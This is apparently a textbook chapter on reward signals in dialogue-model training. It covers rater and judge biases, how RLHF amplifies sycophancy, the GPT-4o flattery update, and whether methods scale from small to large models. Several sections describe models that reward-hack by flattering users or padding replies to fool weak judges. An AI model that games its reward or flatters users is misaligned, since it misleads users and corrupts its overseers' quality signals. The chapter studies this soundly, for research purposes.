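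## Where the scores come from and how training exploits their errors

No software can check whether a conversational reply is good, so developers train on a score that stands in for quality. Every such score has errors, and training favours replies that are mistakenly scored too high as readily as good ones. When the score rises this way without the replies getting better, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

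### What each kind of score measures

| Source of the score | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by paid raters | Which of two replies looks better to someone reading both | False statements the rater doesn't check, and whether the customer's problem went away |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user who chose to click was pleased at that moment | The views of the many who never click, and later regret |
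| Signs in the conversation, such as its length | What the user did next | Why the user did it |
| Similarity to a human reply | How close the reply comes to what one person wrote | Other good replies, and faults in the human's |
| Reward model | A prediction of what raters would choose | Kinds of reply that were rare in its training data |
| Judge | How well the reply fits written grading instructions | Anything the instructions leave out |

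Developers often screen raters by checking whether they agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this check can fail when shared working conditions bias all the raters in the same way. If the shop's supervisors all compare replies at the end of a long shift and pick whichever is quicker to read, they will agree closely.

Clicks come from the system's intended users, but they are sparse and unreliable, as Meta found with BlenderBot 3x. Every conversation also contains other signs of a reply's quality, such as how the user responds. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot's public website to train classifiers that predict this response. A 3-billion-parameter chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Crowd workers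 compared these replies with the chatbot's usual ones, and a language model checked for faults.

| Predicted response used to choose the reply | Wins minus losses (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

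When the chatbot chose replies predicted to keep the user talking, it became more controversial and was no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest it was provoking people into answering. Choosing replies by predicted joy as well as length kept most of the gain in preference and halved the share of controversial replies.

Votes on social media have a similar weakness. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ranking models on 133 million pairs built from Reddit comments. A dull comment in a busy thread can get more votes than a good one in a quiet thread, and early comments get more than late ones. The researchers therefore compared only replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other and had clearly different vote counts. This reduces the effect of timing and traffic, but the votes still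 measure popularity.

Reward models that act as judges can grade any number of replies, but they can pick the right reply for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons such models wrote before choosing between two replies with reasons written by people. In about 20–30% of cases where a model picked the right reply, its reasons were wrong or trivial. With only two options, a judge can do well on a test set by guessing or by relying on a surface feature, then fail when training produces replies that exaggerate that feature.

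### Length and flattery

Long replies often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To tell the difference, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write two versions of the same reply that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had people, four reward models and three commercial language models judge which version was better.

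The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of three human raters 39.4% of the time. They disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of cases, and least often on lists, in about 15%, because people liked lists too. The judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

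Part of the bias was already in the training data. In 2,500 of the human-labelled pairs used to train the four reward models, when only one reply contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model can learn such a preference as a general rule and apply it where people wouldn't. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled the worse reply, disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

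The direction of a length bias depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer replies but that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that one 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the correct mathematics answer 81.2% of the time when it was the short one and 56.2% when it was the long one. For another reward model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%. A standard correction for wordiness would therefore make some of these models worse.

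Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They graded replies from three sets of human preferences, which were collected from paid workers (HH-RLHF), visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

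| Data | All comparisons | User's factual claim was valid | User's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people only weakly prefer agreement, and often where it is deserved. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was strongest on invalid moral claims. That may be partly because Chatbot Arena voters were judging replies to their own messages.

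### How training enlarges a small bias

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show this with the exponential tilt, the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. Suppose a customer wrongly believes the shop accepts returns for 60 days. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with the mistake, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those replies, and $m_0$ the same average over replies that correct it. The tilt changes the share of agreeing replies to $p'$, where

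$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Suppose the model agrees in 20% of its replies, and the reward model gives every agreeing reply 0.6 and every correction 0.5. At the optimum, agreement rises to 23% with $\beta$ at 0.5, 40% with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 97% with $\beta$ at 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that raters picked the agreeing reply in only 52.5% of comparisons. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but the calculation shows that even a slight preference among raters can greatly increase agreement when $\beta$ is small.

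Average rewards can also mislead. Suppose every correction gets 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0.3 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 1.0. Corrections then have the higher average. With $\beta$ at 1, agreement falls from 20% to 18%, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it rises to 79%, because the tilt then strongly favours the few charming replies. A short trial run could therefore miss a problem that appears in a longer one.

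Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a right one, and for each they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies to each question. As the number of candidates increased, the chosen replies agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

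A judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour flattery. For social harmony, Opus instructed the judge to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values and 37.9% when they were neutral. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing. But it was small, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

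One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the known bias from the reward. In the first returns example, subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every agreeing reply would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this form changes the trained model as little as possible. But it needs a reliable detector of undeserved agreement, and training could exploit the detector's errors too.

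In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. Replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Presumably, a brief, assured answer keeps much of its score, while careful qualifications add tokens and increase the penalty.

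Retesting the corrected reward model on recorded replies would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can show whether a bias was removed or just moved elsewhere. Developers have to examine what the newly trained model writes and measure more than the feature they set out to fix. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence of this kind.

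### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with an update to GPT-4o. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out the update in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

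In the shop example, this could happen through a change in the balance between the two scores, even if the scores themselves stayed the same. Suppose the main reward gives 0.8 to a reply that corrects the customer about the returns period and 0.5 to one that agrees, while predicted thumbs give them 0.3 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total, the correction scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. If they make up half, agreement scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.55.

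The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The user signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the update with the same kind of feedback it had used to train it.

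By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good. It published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the other changes, so its account of that reward's role remains its best judgment.

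### A model that learned to fool its judge

The strongest recent result in favour of imitation comes from Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman's *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next. For training data, they split 11,118 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of short written conversations about everyday life, into 76,052 examples.

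One version of the model learned by imitating the real replies. Two others learned by GRPO from a judge's scores, and one of these wrote out its reasoning before answering. The judge was another copy of the untrained Qwen model. For each conversation, the model being trained wrote 16 replies, and the judge scored each on how closely its meaning matched the real reply's and how much of the real reply's information it included.

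The last method also used reasoning but no judge. Let $z$ be the reasoning the model writes before it replies. Since the real reply $y$ could follow many different lines of reasoning, its overall probability is an average over them, and

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

Training raises the right-hand side, and with it a guaranteed minimum for the left. The model learns to imitate the real reply after each line of reasoning. It also receives a reward for each line of reasoning, equal to the log-probability of the real reply after that reasoning, measured relative to the average of 16 attempts. Suppose the shop's model tries two lines of reasoning before predicting an agent's answer. If the real answer has a probability of 0.2 after the first and 0.05 after the second, training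 makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The method therefore combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and its reward comes directly from what a person said.

Two annotators compared replies from each model with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and could call a tie.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Human win rate against the real reply |
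|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting the real reply | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, the untrained model gave a typical token of the real reply a probability of about 3%, the imitation-trained model 18%, and the last model 29%. The judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it.

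The log-probabilities favour imitation and the last method because both train on log-probability. The human comparisons are more informative, and the judge-trained models lost or tied every one. The last method's 2.5-point lead over imitation is too small to mean much with 100 conversations. Imitation's lead of nearly 11 points over the untrained model is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

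The judge-trained models learned to raise their scores by writing long, over-accommodating replies, restating details of the conversation, asking needless questions, repeating earlier turns word for word and putting alternative replies in brackets. The completeness score rewards this because extra text can only help to cover what the real reply contained. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and tried adding a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

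Their judge was a weak model, no larger than the one it graded. They chose it because its scores on the two criteria correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. All the tricks worked less well on Claude. Claude's scores on these criteria correlated above 0.5 with human ratings, but a correlation measured on ordinary replies is little evidence that a judge will score accurately when replies are written to exploit it. The judge-trained models also started from the general-purpose Qwen model, without first imitating DailyDialog, so the experiment compares imitation with a weak judge used alone. Most developers use a judge after imitation.

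### Rewarding replies that pass for human

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published a few months later, used a much stronger judge on a similar task, and its reward-trained models performed competitively. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a particular user's next message, either in a chat with an AI assistant or in a Reddit discussion. The model first imitated real messages, each with a machine-written explanation of what might have led the user to write it. It then trained by GRPO with a 397-billion-parameter judge.

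The judge saw the user's earlier messages, the real next message and the model's attempt, and rated from 1 to 7 which was more likely to be the real one. A score $s$ of 7 meant that the model's message looked far more genuine. The reward was

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6},$$

so scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earned the same 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early runs had produced messages that the judge rated as more human than those of actual humans, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. They also penalized messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

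For comparison, they also trained the same starting model using a judge's score of how similar its message was to the real one. Then 360 people tried to pick out the real message, making a total of 600 choices for each combination of method and setting. The table shows how often they picked the model's message instead.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
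| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward beat imitation in both chat and Reddit, but it beat the similarity reward only in chat. The margins of error were about five or six points.

The similarity reward is most relevant to the earlier failure. Like Gandhi and colleagues, the researchers had a judge compare the model's message with a real one, but people found the resulting messages about as convincing as those from imitation in chat, and more convincing on Reddit. So rewarding similarity to a human reply doesn't have to lead to rambling. In this study, the judge also marked down unsupported content, and the model had first imitated real messages.

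A perfect imitation of the user would score 50%, so at 57%, people must have found something in the model's messages more typical of the user than what the user wrote. By the researchers' reasoning about the cap, that could be a mild form of reward hacking, this time with human judges as the target. The researchers also tested log-probability rewards, which did worse according to an AI judge. That result isn't conclusive evidence against the earlier method, because their test left out the part that imitates the real reply.

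### Keeping a judge in step with people

Both studies tried to reproduce what people say, so they could always use a human reply as the standard. But an assistant should often write better answers than most people would. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used a judge to train an assistant on open-ended conversation and kept checking the judge against human raters.

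Every two weeks, annotators compared replies from the latest versions of the model with those of other models on 200–300 prompts. Five people judged each pair and also rated qualities such as correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Coverage mattered most to them in early, weak versions, and focus became more important as the model improved. An automatic judge tuned only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to want more focused replies.

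During reinforcement learning, the judge compared each new reply with a fixed reply from another model and rated it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring replies one at a time had worked less well because the scores bunched together. Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for length, since the judge tended to rate long replies higher. It also used two other graders to detect replies that padded the answer or withheld it. Some of the padding was needless follow-up questions, which the model had learned to ask in other training tasks where it had to question a simulated user.

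Even so, the first attempt failed. Ratings by a separate judge peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward. For the second attempt, the company switched to a stronger judge and better comparison replies, but the ratings levelled off early. In the third, with further fixes for reward hacking, they rose throughout training. The separate judge predicted that the finished model would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

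That agreement is good evidence that the final gains were real, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Better imitation data had already raised the model's predicted win rate from about 24% to 37% before training with rewards began. The rest of the rise spans both reinforcement learning and a later stage in which the company merged this model with one trained on coding and reasoning.

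### Why some judges held up

The results most plausibly differ because the judges differed in strength. The judge that failed was no larger than the model it graded, the Turing judge was about 50 times larger, and Reflection AI's results improved after it switched to a stronger judge. A larger model may find a given judge's errors sooner, so the judge's strength probably matters relative to the model's.

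Both successful projects also began by imitating suitable examples, so the judge mostly had to rank sensible replies. Both also penalized excessive length. In the DailyDialog study, a length-based reward only led the model to find new ways to raise its score, so a limit on length can't make up for a judge that is easy to exploit. Fresh human labels seem more useful for long training than for short. The Turing study succeeded without them, but Reflection AI needed them to notice that its raters' priorities had changed. No one has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only infer their relative importance.

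Developers can detect some errors in a reward before training begins. Reflection AI scored a few dozen groups of replies from its imitation-trained model and measured how common a habit was and how much more reward replies with that habit received than the alternatives. Using these measurements and one constant fitted to a single earlier run, the company could predict whether training would spread or suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting, and it changed the reward when the predicted change was unwanted. Across 318 training runs, the gains in reward predicted by a related calculation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

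## Whether the gains carry over from small models to large ones

Many of the comparisons so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because training a large model costs much more. Developers often have the same reason to try a method on a small model first. Suppose a developer finds that learning from judged replies improves a small test model. Before paying to train a large one, the developer would want to know whether the same training will help there too, whether settings such as the length of training can stay the same, and whether the small model's judged replies can be reused instead of getting new labels from a supervisor. These are separate questions, since a method can help at every size and still need different settings at each.

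### The same training at different sizes

Sodhi and colleagues repeated part of their customer-service comparison with a model about four times as large. The table gives the percentage of replies on the ABCD dataset that were similar enough to the human agent's to earn the reward.

| Training | 82 million parameters | 355 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.6 | 27.8 |
| Then all replies, no selection | 28.5 | 30.9 |
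| Then filtering | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| Then tagging | 32.1 | 33.4 |

They conclude that the reward-based methods keep a lead of about five points over imitation at both sizes, and that this lead therefore comes from the training method rather than extra capacity. Tagging's lead over imitation grew slightly, from 4.5 points with the smaller model to 5.6 with the larger. But further training on all the replies, good and bad, also helped the larger model much more (3.1 points) than the smaller one (0.9). Compared with that control, tagging's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 2.5, while filtering's stayed at 2.2.

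The benefit of filtering for good replies carried over to the larger model, but the extra benefit of keeping the bad ones with a tag fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap, tagging went from slightly ahead of filtering to level with it. The larger model may have learned more from its original imitation training, so it had less to learn from the bad replies. However, the tagged model's scores vary enough between the paper's tables that the change could be noise. The two models also differ in more than size, because the smaller one is a compressed copy of another model, while the larger one learned directly from text.

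In the best-known result on size, contractors preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on human feedback can outweigh a hundredfold difference in size, at least when the larger model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The result doesn't show that a large model gains as much from that training as a small one.

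Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the same training method to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of standard tests, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters held steady or improved. Size alone doesn't prevent such losses, since InstructGPT also got worse on some standard tests at 175 billion parameters.

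Unlike these two results, *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compares rewards with imitation at several model sizes. It uses three base models and two sets of 100,000 prompts with recorded replies, TULU and INFINITY. One copy of each model learned to imitate the recorded replies. Another wrote eight replies to each prompt and received a reward for how close each came in meaning to the recorded one. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The researchers tried embedding models with 33 million and 8 billion parameters.

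The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares replies to open-ended requests with those of a fixed opponent. The win rates are corrected for reply length.

| Model and data | Imitation | Reward, small scorer | Reward, large scorer | Imitation, then reward, large scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 7B, TULU | 8.3 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 17.5 |
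| Qwen 32B, TULU | 14.1 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 14.9 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 37.1 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The two Qwen models are from the same family, so they are the better pair for comparing sizes. With the small scorer, reward training's lead over imitation fell from 8.2 points at 7 billion parameters to 5.0 at 32 billion on TULU, and from 5.3 to −1.2 on INFINITY. With the large scorer, the lead stayed at 6.0 points on TULU and fell from 9.4 to 5.1 on INFINITY. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger model's weaker result to the small scorer's coarse representation of meaning.

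Llama 8B and Qwen 7B are almost the same size, yet on INFINITY, training on the reward alone did worse than imitation for Llama and better for Qwen. Before training, Llama met only 18.0% of the checkable instructions on a test called IFEval, compared with 42.0% for Qwen. Imitating INFINITY raised Llama's score to 46.2%, while training on the small scorer's reward alone left it at 17.4%. A model of any size that rarely follows instructions produces few replies worth rewarding.

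Models trained by imitation and then with the large scorer's reward beat those trained by imitation alone in all six rows, by 6.4 to 15.6 points, but they also received more training. The researchers adjusted the learning rate for reward training to each model family but used one rate for all the imitation runs, which may have favoured the models trained with the reward.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, covered a much wider range of model sizes, using DPO to make seven models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters sound more human. They started from 557 games in which a person chatted with a human and a machine and guessed which was which. GPT-5 read both conversations in each game, made its own guess and explained it. The researchers condensed these explanations into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style", and GPT-5 rated how well each statement fitted each conversation.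 They then fitted a simple statistical model that weighted the ratings to tell humans from machines. They kept the 16 statements with the largest weights and used the weighted sum of their ratings as a score.

For training data, eight models wrote conversations in which they played medical patients. The researchers paired conversations about the same patient whose scores differed clearly, which gave 7,175 preference pairs. The score rose for all seven models trained on these pairs with DPO, but the gains showed no clear relation to model size. The 1-billion and 14-billion models gained the most. Most of the others were still improving after the tenth pass through the data, so a longer run might have changed the order.

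This score gives by far the most weight to brief, casual replies. Even a very small model can learn to write briefly, which may be why size mattered so little. The effect of size could differ with a reward for solving customers' problems. The 14-billion-parameter model also had an advantage, because an untrained copy of it had written about 15% of the training conversations.

Hasan and colleagues asked people to judge only the 14-billion-parameter model. In 326 comparisons involving three chatbots, it won 61.8% of its matches, compared with 53.6% for the same model before training and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Each chatbot was in only a little over 200 comparisons, so the eight-point gain is uncertain. The study did not include a model trained to imitate the preferred conversations, so it shows that DPO raises the score at many sizes, but not whether DPO beats imitation at any of them.

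Off-the-shelf models differ in training data as well as size. To avoid this problem, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on the same 50 billion tokens of text. They tested mathematics rather than dialogue, training both models with rewards for correct answers to competition-style problems. The larger model scored higher before and after the reward training, but it did not improve more.

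They also pretrained a second 1-billion-parameter model on the same text plus 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics. This model gained much more from rewards than either of the others. On these problems, rewards alone had worked less well than imitation for the original small model, but they worked as well as imitation for the new one. So the ranking of the two methods can change without a change in model size.

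Bansal and colleagues found that they could better predict the result from how often the model could already solve a problem within several tries. This fits the Llama result, where the reward had few good replies to reinforce. If the same holds for conversation, the shop could learn more from how often a model's drafts contain an acceptable reply than from its parameter count. However, both of these models are small by current standards, and the larger is only four times the size of the smaller.

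### Settings chosen on a small model

Developers who compare methods on a small model hope the best one will also be best on a large model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether this holds on school mathematics with four sizes of Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly. Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
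|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Imitation | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (one version) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Among the methods that learn from fixed data, imitation was best at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and worst at 7 billion. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, went from worst to best. Choosing among these methods by their results on the 3-billion model would therefore have meant using the least effective one on the 7-billion model.

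Much of this reversal is due to answer format. The main scoring rule accepts an answer only in a set format, which the untrained 3-billion-parameter model usually didn't use. That model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% under a looser one that searches the text for the answer. Imitation was the best method at that size under the strict rule, but it scored only about 45% under the looser one. It had taught the model the format but made its answers less accurate.

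At 7 billion parameters, the looser rule raises imitation's score by 3.9 points and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, probably because the rule sometimes extracts the wrong number. SimPO then scores about 80.9% and imitation about 80.3%, so nearly all of the 9.4-point gap disappears. Li also attributes the reversal to formatting and suggests that larger models learn the format more easily without a reference model constraining them.

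Size may still matter for another reason. The imitation runs used the solutions supplied with the problems, while the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves 31% of the problems can learn a lot from the supplied solutions, but a 7-billion-parameter model that already solves 76% has much less to learn and may lose something by copying their style. Llama 2's developers also found imitation less useful in conversation once their model wrote about as well as its annotators. If this explanation is right, the best method depends on how good the model is compared with its examples, and a larger model reaches their level sooner.

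Li also kept the learning rate and each method's own settings the same at every model size, so a method can fall in the ranking at a given size because its settings are a poor fit for that size. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models are less certain than they look, because a software fault made repeated runs identical, and after fixing it Li repeated only runs at smaller sizes.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, cite these reversals as a reason not to look for a single best setting. They studied how to divide a fixed number of labelled examples between imitation and a later stage of DPO or GRPO. If $r$ is the share spent on imitation and $P(r)$ the resulting score, they call a share near-optimal when

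$$P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r'),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss the developer will tolerate, such as 5% of the best score.

Suppose the shop can afford 10,000 labels and tries five ways of dividing them on its small model.

| Share spent on imitation | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 70 |
| 25% | 70 | 88 |
| 50% | 74 | 87 |
| 75% | 75 | 85 |
| 100% | 71 | 80 |

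The best share is 75% for the small model and 25% for the large one, so the exact optimum doesn't carry over. If any score within 5% of the best is acceptable, the small model must score at least 71.25, which it does with shares of 50% and 75%. The large model must score at least 83.6, which it does with shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. Both of the small model's acceptable shares also work for the large model, and the shop would lose at most three points by using either.

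Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. They recommend trying five shares on the smallest model in a family and choosing the middle of its acceptable range. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this choice was also acceptable for the larger model in 94.3% of cases with a tolerance of 5%, and 97.1% with a tolerance of 10%.

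These success rates partly reflect how success was defined. With a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable range covered 55% to 75% of all possible shares on most tasks, so even a random choice would often have passed. The range also tends to widen for larger models because they score higher and the tolerance is a percentage of the best score. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of 4 points if the best score is 40, and 8 points if it is 80. The researchers point out both effects and don't claim that larger models are less sensitive to the division. A stricter test would compare their procedure with always dividing the labels equally.

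The results still give some practical guidance. In mathematics, spending nothing on imitation consistently did worse than other ways of dividing the budget. When the researchers made imitation examples up to ten times as expensive as preference pairs, an even wider range of divisions was acceptable. However, they trained and tested each model on the same kind of task, and most runs used at most 15,000 labels. A general assistant has to handle requests unlike those in its training data, and a small model may be a poorer guide there.

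A small model can also help choose training prompts. ByteDance had added five million new prompts to its original million, but its models did not improve. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this to inaccurate scores. A judge model compared each reply with a reference answer and rated the reply higher on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read these replies, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that led the judge to overrate them.

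Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of prompts on which a model with about 25 billion parameters had scored lowest, reasoning that these left more to learn and less to exploit. To save computation, they used the same prompts for a model with about 150 billion parameters. Training on these prompts, starting with coding and mathematics, improved on the original training at both sizes. It is plausible that the selection would also work for the larger model, because about 90% of prompts had received suspiciously high scores at both sizes. A fresh selection for the larger model might have worked better, but they did not make one.

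### Judgments and preferences from small models

A small model can also supply the training signal. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained large models on labels produced by much smaller ones. It measured success by how far this training closed the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, a large model that reaches 75% with the small model's labels has closed half the gap.

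A large model trained on a small model's labels can do better than those labels because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs, and because random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out. But it will copy mistakes that follow a pattern, such as always preferring the longer reply. On ordinary language tasks, the large models usually did better than the small ones. Predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer was much harder, and simple training on the small model's labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This is discouraging for dialogue because reward models have to make that prediction.

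Delta learning requires less of the small models because the pairs of replies they write only need to show the right direction for improvement. These pairs were enough to improve an 8-billion-parameter student model.

Another approach reuses the change that training made in a small model. Putting the small model's implied reward under DPO into the tilt formula for a large model gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(y \mid x)}.$$

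Suppose training changed the small shop model's probabilities after "Refund" from 0.5 to 0.6 for "issued", from 0.3 to 0.35 for "sent" and from 0.2 to 0.05 for "denied". The untrained large model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying each by the small model's ratio of new to old probability, then rescaling so they sum to 1, gives about 0.44, 0.43 and 0.12. The large model is now much less likely to write "denied", without any training of its own.

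*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applied this one token at a time and made large Llama models more helpful and more factual without further training. The method requires running three models with a shared vocabulary for every reply. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) avoids running three models for every reply by training the large model to reproduce the change that training made to the small one. With either method, the large model also picks up any unwanted behavior the small one learned in training, such as giving in to customers who are wrong.

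Small models can also score a larger model's replies during reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model did for a 175-billion-parameter chatbot. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, varying the sizes of both the judge and the model being trained. They repeatedly had the model write two stories for each prompt, had the judge pick one, and trained the model on the pair with DPO.

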